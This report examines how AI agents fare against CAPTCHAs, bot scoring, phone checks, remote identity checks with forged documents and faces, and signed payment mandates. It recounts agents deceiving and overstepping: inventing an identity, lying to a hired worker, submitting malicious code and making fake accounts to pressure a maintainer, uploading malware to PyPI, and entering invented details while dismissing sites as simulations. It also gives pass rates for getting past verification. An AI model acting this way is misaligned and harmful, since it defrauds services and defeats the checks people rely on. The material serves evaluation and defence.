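The survival simulation described by Inverted Passion suggests how much an agent's behaviour may depend on its circumstances. Both agents had the same tools and nearly the same instructions, including the offer of a million more tokens for every $100 earned. One was told it had a million tokens left, and the other 10,000. The agent with a million invented an identity and applied for a $120 spreadsheet job, citing work experience it could not back up. The agent with 10,000 kept to lawful methods and ended with the words "I'd rather die honest at 418 tokens than rich by breaking verification systems".

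One run of each kind is too few to show that a larger token budget makes agents dishonest, and the blogger calls the study exploratory. The agent with 10,000 tokens constantly counted them and dropped options that it thought would use too many. Filling in a long form uses tokens, so it may have held back partly to save them. The other agent ran for 50 turns and had far more opportunities to meet a form asking for its name. Even an agent that refuses nine such forms in ten will probably lie on one if it meets enough of them.

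*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports experiments on agents under financial pressure. The agents ran businesses in a simulated economy, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. The researchers found that losses can change which tools an agent uses to try to recover the money, and how often it uses them. The available options were often harmful, such as dealing on the dark web. The researchers also tested how readily browser agents would complete a purchase at a simulated checkout whose interface hid that the purchase was illicit. In December 2026, they repeated the experiments with 16 newer models, including two "abliterated" models, whose weights had been edited to suppress refusals.

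The checkout is the part of the experiment closest to an identity check. A date-of-birth box looks the same whether the date is the user's, a stranger's or invented, so an agent that relies on the page for signs of wrongdoing may never refuse. But because the checkout was simulated, the experiment measures agents' willingness and not their ability to pass a real check.

AISI (2026) reports that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. So an evaluator can't estimate an agent's attempt rate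 by asking it what it would do.

An agent's beliefs about its surroundings also matter. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of an exercise in which Claude tried to get an account on PyPI, a public library of Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It found no free number, then tried and failed to get money to pay for one, but eventually obtained the account by other means and uploaded malware. Its attempts were genuine, including those that failed. But Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it. It is unclear whether Claude would have tried as hard had it known.

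Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat an agent's bad behaviour as important evidence even when the agent has decided that its environment is fake, as both agents in the survival simulation did. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. By the same logic, a refusal in an obvious simulation isn't strong evidence that the agent would refuse at a real bank.

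### When anyone can retrain the model

A model's tendency to refuse comes from training and is stored in its weights, so anyone who has the weights can usually remove it. AISI found that basic techniques cheaply remove refusals from models with downloadable weights. The user can also disable any additional monitoring, and the developer can't repair a copy running on someone else's machine.

Inability is harder to remove through training than unwillingness. To learn to pass a check it currently fails, a model would need examples of success or somewhere to practise. Training also cannot give it a face or a credit bureau file, which some checks require.

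For a downloadable model, the results with refusals overridden are a better guide to the danger than the 7.5% in the invented example, despite their faults. Someone who removed the refusals would have an agent that attempts all 40 cases. Unless the editing had damaged its abilities, it would pass at least as often as before, and perhaps far more often.

Refusals offer more protection when a company hosts the model, because the company can watch for abuse, close accounts and fix weaknesses. Even so, in every system it has tested, AISI has found a jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) that works across many kinds of harmful request. Companies have put the most effort into preventing biological misuse, and AISI found that other harmful requests, a category that includes identity fraud, are often much easier to get through.

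A developer who wants to release a model's weights could try to keep the model from gaining the ability at all, by leaving the relevant material out of its training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this method worked on protein-modelling systems, but that later retraining might undo its effect. The method looks even less promising for identity checks, because passing them takes skills that ordinary customers want, such as filling in forms and editing images.

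## Is a CAPTCHA the same kind of barrier as a legal identity check?

Better models will probably get past any check that depends on skills such as filling in forms and reading images. CAPTCHAs began as tests of such skills. A bank's identity check depends instead on whether a particular person exists and has agreed to be the customer, and skill cannot make that true. Identity checks may therefore remain a barrier for longer than CAPTCHAs.

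### The puzzle and the score behind it

A CAPTCHA was originally a problem that people found easy and computers could not solve, such as reading distorted letters. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how generative models broke the text puzzles and deep learning broke the picture puzzles. Two well-known services, Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile, then replaced puzzles with scores based on visitors' behaviour.

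A site, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters its traffic, starts checking whether a visitor is automated before the visitor sees any test. It looks at the network address, because a request from a data center is more likely to be automated than one from a home connection. It runs small pieces of code to check that the browser is the one named in the request. It may also record how the pointer moves, how fast the visitor types and which pages they open. According to *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026), Cloudflare combines known fingerprints, code checks and machine-learning models into a bot score, an estimate of how likely a request is to be automated.

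The site's owner decides what to do with the score. Owners typically let low-risk visitors through, block the most suspicious and give the rest a puzzle. When a visitor passes, the CAPTCHA provider issues a token, a short code that the browser sends with the form. The site's server then checks the token with the provider. Tokens expire within minutes so that nobody can stockpile them.

An agent can click all the right pictures and still be turned away. AI Productivity's *CAPTCHAs Still Catch AI Agents, New Research Finds* summarises work by Roundtable AI, which found that current systems can still tell agents from people, more because agents behave differently over a whole session than because the puzzles are hard. A United Nations University blog post describes software that uses general-purpose AI models to solve the picture grids of reCAPTCHA v2, an older version, on real websites in two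 or three seconds. The pictures themselves therefore offer little protection now, and any further protection depends on whether a site scores its visitors and how strictly. A very strict site will also lose some of its human customers.

The companies that sell CAPTCHAs don't claim that they are impossible to get past. hCaptcha (2026) argues that they remain effective partly because they slow attackers down and raise their costs, which reduces the total number of attacks. Delay and added cost are a reasonable defense against someone who wants ten thousand accounts, but they are less likely to stop an AI agent that wants only one and can spend all day getting it.

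### Humanity's Last Line of Verification

*HLL* (short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), a benchmark published by Song, Su and colleagues in June 2026, tests agents on the puzzle and on a small part of the scoring. It uses simulated web pages with ten types of puzzle, including typing distorted text, sliding a piece into a gap, clicking icons in a given order and putting scrambled tiles back in place. The agent sees the page, clicks or drags something, sees the result and continues until it submits an answer or runs out of steps or time.

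The researchers ran all ten types on a clean page and again on a page cluttered with irrelevant or deceptive content. Five types also have a harder version, with tighter tolerances or more confusing images. Eight types have a version that counts a correct answer only if the record of clicks, drags and page changes fits the way the puzzle is supposed to be solved. That makes 33 combinations. The table gives each model's average success rate in per cent.

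| Model | Clean page (10 types) | Cluttered page (10 types) | Harder puzzles (5 types) | Process checked (8 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 26.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
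| GLM-5V | 16.2 | 16.2 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

Distorted text, the oldest kind of CAPTCHA, no longer stops the leading models. On a clean page, four of them read it correctly every time, and Grok 4 did so almost every time. Clicking icons in order was much harder, and even Opus 4.6 succeeded only 55.5% of the time. Weak models failed because they misread the text or the category they were meant to pick. Mid-level models often found the right target but clicked or dragged slightly off it. When the strongest models failed, it was mostly on puzzles that took several moves, where they had to keep track of an order or of a board that changed as they went.

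The columns cover different sets of puzzles, so it is fairer to compare scores on the same puzzle types. On the five types that have a harder version, Opus 4.6 averaged about 98% on the ordinary version and 62% on the harder one. On the eight types with a process check, which counts how the puzzle was solved as well as the answer, it fell from 88% to under 24%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 71% to 45% and ranked first. Opus 4.6 restored scrambled tiles 96.5% of the time when only the answer counted and never when the process counted too. A drop that large seems to reflect a mismatch between how the model interacts with the page and what the rule accepts, more than a lack of skill, and further training might well fix it.

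Small differences in the table probably mean little. GPT-5.4 did better at the sliding puzzle on a cluttered page than on a clean one (100% against 68.5%), which is hard to explain except by chance or some quirk of the set-up. The researchers also built the process check themselves. It covers behaviour on the page but does not reproduce a commercial system, which would also check the network address and might have records of the same browser from many other sites.

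An agent that fails most CAPTCHA attempts may still get through by retrying. If a site allowed five attempts and each had an independent 24% chance of success, the agent would get through with probability 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75%. Real sites make this harder by treating repeated failures as a sign of a bot, so the attempts would not be independent.

Song and colleagues conclude that agents cannot yet reliably replace humans at these checks. That was fair for the models they tested, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer ones. One of these encountered CAPTCHAs on the real internet, and the result was rather different from a benchmark score.

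### From a hired worker to a real registration

In early 2023, before GPT-4 was released, METR (then part of the Alignment Research Center) tested whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA by asking a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 falsely replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the solution. The model couldn't browse the web by itself, so a researcher carried out its actions. Hiring somebody to solve a CAPTCHA also takes an account and a means of payment.

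OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, handed CAPTCHAs to its user. By July 2025, a user of its successor, ChatGPT agent, had posted screenshots of it clicking Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" box and carrying on with its task. The agent had no puzzle to solve, because the box is the visible part of a scoring system, which let the agent through on that occasion.

The case of Claude Mythos 5 is more informative because the model met several barriers in a single run, when it tried to raise money for a phone number to register on PyPI. According to Anthropic's timeline of the run's 1,881 actions, the model began trying email providers around action 85, looked for a phone number from about action 300 to 560, and published the package only around action 1,400.

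In its own account, Anthropic mentions "bot protection" on PyPI's registration page but gives little detail. The detail comes from the transcript Anthropic released, which runs to more than 1,000 pages. Dellinger (2026), in *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*, reports that Colin Fraser, a data scientist, read through it and found the model struggling with CAPTCHAs. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes a passage in which the model had to pick the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images repeatedly, doubting each conclusion, until the challenge expired.

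Dellinger's headline overstates the case, because the CAPTCHA greatly delayed the model but didn't stop it from getting an account. InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that the model read distorted text easily and learned to pass the picture tests, but at first spent over two minutes thinking, so its token expired. It got through once it worked faster.

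Mythos 5 never got a phone number. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the model avoided the phone check by going back and finding a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. If every acceptable provider had required a number, the model might have been stuck, however good it had become at picking the odd shape out in a CAPTCHA.

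Nobody asked for a legal identity at any step, so the incident doesn't show how the model would have handled a bank's identity check. Anthropic's researchers later replayed the run up to action 81 and asked the model why it was continuing. It said, among other things, that it would abort if it met "genuine-looking identity verification". That is weak evidence of what it would do, because Anthropic also found cases in training where models entered invented personal or financial details on application forms and justified it by saying that the site was only a simulation, as Mythos 5 said about PyPI.

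### A skill, a fact and a phone number

The barriers arguably differ in kind because a CAPTCHA tests an ability, so a model that learns to solve it passes, and so does every copy of that model. An identity check tests whether the named person exists, is the applicant and will answer for the account. A model does not gain a legal identity by becoming more capable.

The two barriers also differ in liability. Someone who lends an agent a passport stays on the bank's records, while someone who solves a CAPTCHA for it need have no further involvement. Courts may attribute an agent's actions to a person even without an identity check. Techdirt reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held that under federal hacking law a person, rather than an AI agent, is the one who accesses a computer. Techdirt adds that it is difficult to work out which person. Unlike a CAPTCHA,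 which doesn't help identify that person, an identity check settles much of the question in advance.

There are two complications. First, modern bot detection also relies on facts, such as the network address, and being more capable doesn't give a model a home internet connection. But these are mostly facts about equipment, and having the right equipment doesn't make anyone answerable for an account. The second complication is more serious: a bank can't directly observe that a person exists and consents. It sees images, numbers and database records, and models are learning to produce convincing images. The liveness check in particular is close to a CAPTCHA, since it also looks for signs that a human is present.

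The argument is therefore about what a check is meant to establish, and it doesn't imply that an identity check is harder to fool. It does imply that the deception can be discovered later. If an agent opens a bank account with a forged passport, the bank may discover next week or next year that the customer doesn't exist. Solving a CAPTCHA leaves nothing to discover, because the agent really has solved the puzzle.

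Phone verification falls between a CAPTCHA and an identity check. Like an identity check, it tests a fact about the applicant, that they can receive messages at a certain number, and skill alone didn't get Mythos 5 that number. But unlike a legal identity, a phone number can be bought lawfully. An agent with money could have bought one, so a better model might get past the phone check indirectly, by first becoming better at earning money.

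Verifying a phone number by text message can be a weak identity check in countries that require ID to register a SIM card, while in others it may only require paying a small fee for a number. Evaluators would do better to sort barriers by whether passing them requires skill, money or a person who will take responsibility for the agent. A CAPTCHA mostly requires skill, a phone check mostly requires money, and a full know-your-customer (KYC) check requires such a person, if nobody cheats.

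### Sites that let agents in

For most of the history of CAPTCHAs, a site that recognised a visitor as software turned it away. In 2026 sites could no longer be assumed to do this, because many of the programs were acting for customers, and a shop that blocked them all might lose sales. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) cites a count by DataDome, a bot-detection company, of more than 6.6 billion requests from AI agents in a single month of the second quarter.

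One response is to let agents declare themselves. Under a draft standard called Web Bot Auth, the agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys and registers the public one. The agent signs its requests with the private key, and the site checks the signature against the public key. Cloudflare recognises agents that sign their requests this way. Amazon offers signing as a setting in its browser for agents, and says in *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* that it reduces CAPTCHAs at sites that admit verified bots. Visa's protocol, which is built on the standard, lets merchants link a registered agent to a consumer's identity.

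A signature is more like an identity check than like a CAPTCHA, because it gives the site some idea of whom to complain to and doesn't test what the agent can do. But it proves only that the signer holds the key. Xu and colleagues point out that a human, a simple script and an agent with the same credential look identical to the site.

They and others have therefore designed reverse CAPTCHAs, which agents should pass and simple bots should fail. In the version by Xu and Li, the site's software picks random names and values, writes them into a long story and asks a question about it. The software can compute the answer directly because it chose the facts, but the visitor has to understand the text. Eight language models answered 96.5% of these challenges correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens. This token use is partly meant to deter abuse. It is trivial for an agent doing one useful thing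 but adds up for somebody sending a million junk requests, much as a human's time does with an ordinary CAPTCHA.

The *ACAPTCHA* design also keeps people out, by means of a time limit τ chosen so that

T(AI) ≪ τ ≪ T(human)

where T is the time needed to read the instructions, work out what to do and carry out several linked steps. Mythos 5 ran out of time on picture puzzles meant for humans, so being faster than people is evidently not something agents manage at every task. The design avoids the problem by using only text. Its tests so far are preliminary, and the human side of them was a simulation based on models of human cognition.

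Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents without a challenge. They recorded 720 visits to shopping pages by twelve people, six kinds of bot and three kinds of agent, and their classifiers distinguished the three groups with an average accuracy of 95.8%. The sample is small, and an agent trying to pass for human might be harder to detect. Still, the result fits Roundtable AI's finding that agents are recognisable by their behaviour.

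Reverse challenges carry a risk for the agent's user. Yan and colleagues showed that a site could disguise multiple-choice questions as a CAPTCHA and use the answers to identify the model behind the agent. Asked to choose a colour of the rainbow, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 picked blue 20 times out of 20 and DeepSeek V4 Flash picked red every time. With ten such questions, the researchers identified the model from among 25 with 99% accuracy. A malicious site could then choose an attack that works on that model.

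None of these challenges identifies who the agent is working for. An agent with no owner would understand the story about as well as one sent by a paying customer, so a site that relied on a reverse challenge alone would admit both. Signing is a bigger obstacle for an ownerless agent, because the site can decide whose keys to accept and what their holders may do. Amazon gives the example of a supplier that admits one financial company's agents at up to 100 requests a minute, blocks all other signed agents, and doesn't let the admitted agents create accounts.

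## Can forged documents and generated faces get through remote identity checks?

A remote know-your-customer (KYC) check relies on pictures of an applicant's identity document and face. An AI agent has neither, but image generators can now produce convincing pictures of both. In US government tests, commercial systems accepted between zero and 88% of fakes, so a forger's chances depend heavily on which system the bank uses.

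### What a picture can show

A bank clerk who holds a passport can tilt it, feel it and look closely at the printing. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) explains that many security features depend on the material itself, such as iridescent ink that glitters under ordinary light. A photograph records only how the material looked from one angle. A bank that accepts a photograph infers that a physical document was in front of the camera, that a state issued it and that the applicant has it. That inference was fairly safe when faking the photograph took skill and time, but image generators have made faking it much easier.

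The bank infers from the video of a face that the person on the passport is in front of the camera now. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) explains that software can replace one person's face with another's in live video, and that the new face copies the movements of the person behind it. When the bank asks the applicant to turn their head, the false face turns too, so the bank can tell that somebody is there but not whether they are the person on the passport.

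A live face swap needs a person in front of the camera. An agent working alone would instead need video of a fully generated person who could follow instructions in real time, and Firc and colleagues did not test this. Results on face swaps therefore apply more to human fraudsters, or to agents with human helpers, than to agents working alone.

### Tests on forged documents

Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *FantasyID*, tested four leading forgery detectors on mock identity cards, which they designed because the authorities restrict tampering with real documents. They printed 362 cards, captured each with two phones and a scanner, and then digitally altered faces or text. They did not retrain the detectors on the cards. With the threshold set to hold one kind of error to 10%, the other kind came close to 50%. Whether those errors were missed forgeries or rejected customers,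 a bank could not rely on such a detector alone.

In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on receipts, invoices, exam papers and other documents, though not identity cards. Half the images were real and AI had generated or altered the rest, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector averaged 70.2%. On photographed documents altered with one recent image editor, none scored above 55%. They then trained their own detector on 46,000 photographed documents and had it examine the part of each image with the most text, where traces of generation are easiest to find. It averaged 85.3%, so training on documents evidently helps, but it scored only 60.6% on that editor's images.

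Generated portraits are difficult to spot too. Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026), in *Beyond Generation*, showed AI models a real photograph and a generated one side by side. GPT-5.2 picked out the fake 82.5% of the time on average, and 97.9% of the time for the generator whose portraits were easiest to detect. A bank has a harder task because it sees only one portrait, with no real one to compare it to.

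Vinogradov was more reassuring, concluding that people may be overestimating the risk of forensic-quality forgeries. He generated document images with several public models and examined them as a forensic specialist would. The models imitated the general look of a document but not the fine structure that printing methods and security features leave behind. He reported no pass rates, however, and an automated check of a phone photograph may be much less thorough than a specialist's examination.

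The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven commercial document checkers in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, using genuine identity documents from Maryland and California and fakes supplied with the help of its investigators. Five accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One accepted over 10% of the fakes but less than 3% of the genuine documents.

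Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the best checker accepted 0.88% of fakes and wrongly rejected 3.15% of genuine documents. Another wrongly rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of fakes. A genuine document was therefore about 110 times as likely as a fake to pass the first checker (96.85/0.88), but only about 7 times as likely to pass the second (99.4/13.79). A pass from the first is much stronger evidence that a document is real, although both companies could truthfully advertise a good result.

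### Tests on faces

The same program tested 12 passive liveness systems, which only analyse the image, and six active ones, which ask the applicant to do something. Three active systems and one passive system met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. In an earlier round, the median system made errors on 2% of attacks with screens and printouts, and the worst on 88%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

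Face matching did better, with 10 of 16 systems in the 2025 tests meeting all the minimum standards. But a match doesn't show that either picture is real.

Firc and colleagues built a prototype that prompts people to perform random gestures and checks the video for flaws as they do. In tests, it accepted two of 72 sessions with live face swaps and rejected four of 36 genuine ones. The gestures made swaps easier to detect. Given a random swap and a random genuine session, the underlying detector gave the swap the more suspicious score about 88% of the time when the person held still, and about 99% when it averaged over the gestures. However, only six people took part, and one type of gesture made detection worse against one of the two face-swap programs.

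| Test | System | Fakes accepted | Genuine rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS, documents | Accepted the fewest fakes | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| DHS, documents | Rejected the fewest genuine documents | 13.79% | 0.6% |
| DHS, active liveness | Accepted the fewest attacks | 0% | 6% |
| DHS, passive liveness | The only one to meet the standard for attacks | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Firc and colleagues, live face swaps | Research prototype | 2.8% | 11.1% |

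The rows are not directly comparable, because the attacks differed. The international standard for testing liveness checks covers what an attacker shows to a camera, such as a printed photograph or a mask. Firc and colleagues note that it does not cover video inserted digitally, which is how a face swap reaches the bank. A system can therefore do well under the standard without being tested against face swaps.

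A bank must also consider how many real customers it turns away. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on genuine volunteers with three phones. In office light, seven of the nine kept wrongful rejections below 3% on every phone. In dim light only one did, and another rejected 66% of the volunteers on one phone. The study did not measure attacks, but a bank that loses customers this way may be tempted to loosen the threshold.

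Arun Vemury, a DHS adviser on biometrics, thinks document and liveness checks can catch up with face recognition. In HSToday's *Facial Recognition Tech Challenges Are Accelerating Long-Term Results, S&T Says*, he attributes the strength of face recognition partly to decades of independent government testing, which the other two checks have not had. This is plausible, but the fakes those checks must catch improve every year, while faces have not changed over those decades.

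### How often do forgeries succeed outside the laboratory?

Fraud statistics are a poor guide to whether forgeries get through, because a customer accepted on forged documents looks like any other in the bank's records, perhaps for years. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, linked about 1.6 million of the suspicious-activity reports filed in 2021 to identity, or 42% of that year's total. That figure covers stolen accounts as well as false documents, and it predates today's image generators.

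Most of the newer figures come from companies that sell identity checks. According to Biometric Update's *Scale of AI fraud makes legacy identity verification inadequate*, a report by PYMNTS Intelligence and Trulioo, an identity-verification vendor, estimates that doing the bare minimum costs financial institutions up to $34 billion a year. The academic survey *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) cites a 2025 poll by Forrester and Experian, which also sells identity checks, in which 69% of organisations in India thought their KYC systems were inadequate against AI-generated documents. The poll measures how worried organisations are, not how much fraud occurs. The survey also refers to documented cases of AI-generated documents passing automated checks, but these can't be used to calculate a success rate because they don't include failed attempts.

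### Fifty attempts at 2%

As with CAPTCHAs, a low pass rate may offer little protection against someone who can keep trying. A remote attacker works in private and can repeat an attempt cheaply, as *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) points out. In an invented example, 2% of forgeries pass and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that all 50 attempts fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, so the chance of at least one success is

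1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

Even against the best document checker in the DHS tests, where each attempt would have a 0.88% chance of success, someone making 50 independent attempts would have about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because verifiers link them by looking for a face, device, address or document number they have seen before, or for the same picture with new details. Vinogradov found that one online seller of forged documents used a fixed set of templates and a small number of backgrounds, so a verifier that identifies one of the seller's forgeries has a good chance of recognising others. If the verifier in the example linked the attempts after three rejections and blocked all later ones, the chance of success would fall from 64% to about 6% (1 − 0.98³). The verifier could also close an account that had already passed.

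Attempts can also be related through the kind of document submitted. If 2% of forgeries pass because the software misses all forgeries of one kind of document in fifty, someone who submits the same kind fifty times still has only a 2% chance overall, because the result is the same every time. But a forger who learns from each rejection has better odds on later attempts.

So the 64% is best taken as a warning about what happens when nobody compares applications. Comparing them works best when banks use the same verification company or exchange information about rejected applicants, because otherwise each bank sees only the applications it receives.

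### Documents that carry the issuer's signature

Better images don't help a forger when the issuer has digitally signed the document's data. The issuer puts the holder's details and portrait through a mathematical function that produces a short fingerprint of the data, called a hash, and signs the hash with a private key that nobody else has. The bank recomputes the hash from the data it receives and checks the signature with the issuer's public key. If anyone has changed one letter of the name or swapped the portrait, the hash no longer matches the signature and the check fails. A forger can't produce a valid signature for false data without the private key.

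A signature alone does not prevent copying, because an exact copy of the data carries the same valid signature. Many passport chips therefore hold a second private key that never leaves the chip. The reader sends a random number, and the chip returns a result that can only be calculated with that key, which shows that the chip is the original. Mobile driving licences, which are official licences stored on a phone, use a key tied to the phone in much the same way. So does the EU digital identity wallet, an app that will be able to hold a person's identity card, driving licence and other documents.

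Signed portraits can also help detect generated faces. Amada, Kakizaki and Miyagawa (2025), in *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images*, found that a detector became significantly more accurate when it could compare the video with a registered photograph assumed to be genuine. A passport chip supplies such a photograph but does not show who is in front of the camera, so a bank that reads the chip still needs a liveness check. Phone credentials usually rely on the phone's lock instead, which shows only that someone was able to unlock the phone.

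### Who has signed documents in December 2026?

Passport chips are the oldest of the three, and the United States has put them in its ordinary passports since 2007. Many people have no passport, though.

Whether someone in the United States can get a mobile driving licence depends on the state they live in. Christopher Miller, a payments analyst at Javelin Strategy & Research, says in a Payments Journal article quoted by Biometric Update that some states have had digital identity documents for almost ten years while others "still can't get out of their own way". Merchants had no reason to accept the documents when nobody had one, which left people with no reason to get one. Miller expects every state to issue some form of digital identity document within a decade or so.

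The EU gave its member states until 24 December 2026 to offer a digital identity wallet. By mid-September, only three of the 27 had done so, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported that Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official, said practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements, which may explain why he was more pessimistic than the September count would suggest.

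### Will signatures end the race?

The evidence suggests that many of the remote checks now on sale are weak, and that a good one may not stay good unless it is regularly retested against new generators. Some results support the view that forgery is outrunning these checks. One image editor defeated every detector Fu and colleagues tried, and five document checkers fell short of the DHS minimum. However, the best commercial systems accepted very few fakes. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* describes document forgery as having grown from an isolated crime into a "systemic, scalable threat", but also finds that each advance in forgery has prompted new methods of detection.

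Signed credentials seem to make the quality of a forged document's picture irrelevant, provided that the bank insists on a signature. Most banks can't yet, because they would lose every customer without a signed document. The EU wallet will be voluntary, and Estonia's information-system authority (RIA) says in *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* that people may go on using other electronic identification, such as an ID card or Mobile ID. Those alternatives are also cryptographic, so accepting them does little harm, but a bank that accepts photographs instead gives a forger the same chance as before, however many honest customers have switched.

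But moving most applicants to signed credentials would make it easier to be strict with the rest. Suppose a bank has 100,000 genuine applicants and a photo check that wrongly rejects 6% of them. It must turn away 6,000 people or review them by hand. If 90% of applicants use signed credentials instead, the same check wrongly rejects only 600, and staff could closely examine every doubtful photograph or ask those applicants to visit a branch.

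Fraud at issuance is harder to fix. A signature proves that the issuer vouched for the data, but an issuer can be deceived. If someone obtains a wallet with a forged document or in another person's name, its signature will still pass every bank's check. The European Commission adopted rules on enrolling people in the wallet in April 2026. Namirial's *Status-Check* (2026), a blog post from a digital-identity company, argues that the first real test will be whether countries can enrol people simply, securely and at scale. These aims conflict to some extent, because the simplest way to enrol millions of people is through a phone camera. Wherever a country requires only a photograph and a selfie, its wallet will be no harder to get fraudulently than an account at a bank that checks the same things. One successful forgery would then be worth more, because it would open accounts at every bank that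 trusts the wallet until the issuer noticed and revoked the wallet.

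## How can a verified person authorise an agent to bank, pay and open accounts?

An agent does not need to forge identity documents if a verified person or company authorises it to act on their behalf. That person or company is the agent's principal, and answers for what the agent does. The crude way to delegate is to give the agent a card number or banking password, which lets it do nearly everything the principal could. Payment companies have been designing delegated credentials, which give the agent limited, revocable permission to act in the principal's name.

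### One purchase, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) shows how this can work. An early version of AP2 gives the example of someone telling an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. Under the rules in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

The shopper's bank checked her identity when she opened her account, perhaps years ago, and AP2 plays no part in that check. She has since added her card to a digital wallet. The wallet company holds the card details so that the agent doesn't have to.

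The agent then drafts two mandates: a checkout mandate, which sets out what it may buy, and a payment mandate, which sets out how it may pay. Because the shopper will be away when the price falls, both mandates are "open", meaning they set limits instead of approving a particular order. She reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary, predictable code, not a language model. If she approves, her phone signs the mandates with a private key. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the agent's private key. AP2 recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

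When the price drops to $95, the shop sends the agent a signed checkout listing the goods and the price. For that order, the agent fills in "closed" mandates, which include a hash of the checkout, and signs them with its own key. It sends the payment mandates to the wallet company, which checks the signatures and the limits before releasing a payment credential. The agent passes the credential to the shop along with the checkout mandates. The shop confirms that the hash matches the checkout it sent and that the order is within the shopper's limits. Its payment processor confirms that the credential is for this checkout, and the shopper's bank can still decline the payment or ask her to confirm it.

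AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so all these checks must run in predictable code, even if the shop uses a language model to talk to customers. If the agent tried to order $140 boots, the shop and the wallet company should each reject the mandate.

Before the agent buys anything, the shopper can stop it by removing her card from the wallet or asking her bank to block the card. Otherwise the agent's permission ends when the mandate expires. Once the shop has the money, she needs a refund, as with any other purchase.

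Each party learns only part of this. The shop learns what she bought, where to send it and that she had agreed to limits covering the order, but the agent must not show the shop any limits the shop doesn't need to check. The wallet company learns the amount but sees only the hash of the checkout. The shop's signature on the checkout must contain randomness, because otherwise someone could hash thousands of likely orders and see which matched. The bank and the card network can learn that an agent was involved and whether the shopper was present. The agent has her request and probably her address, but should never receive her card number. Nobody except the bank needs to see her passport or tax number.

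The shop relies on a signature, so it needs some reason to believe that the signing key belongs to a real customer. The early version of AP2 leaves open who should vouch for these keys, but suggests banks, card networks, governments or merchants. In the meantime, companies are meant to keep their own lists of approved agents. The current version also allows an agent company on a trusted list to sign in place of the shopper. The shop then has only that company's word that the shopper agreed, which is a weakness if the company's own software made a mistake.

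Some instructions are also too vague for code to check. AP2's other example is a request for two concert tickets for up to $1,000, as close to the stage as possible. A program can check the price, but three sets of seats might qualify. The seller can ask the user to choose or sell her the cheapest, so the mandate enforces her budget more reliably than her preference for seats near the stage.

### Who pays when something goes wrong?

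AP2 leaves open who bears a loss. Its early version includes the principle that responsibility should nearly always fall on a user, merchant or card issuer rather than the agent, but lets each payment network set its own rules. Whoever settles a dispute can use the mandates as evidence. If the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the shopper approves the order, her signature shows that she approved blue shoes. If the agent exceeds her budget in her absence, anyone can see the overspend by comparing the order with the mandate she signed.

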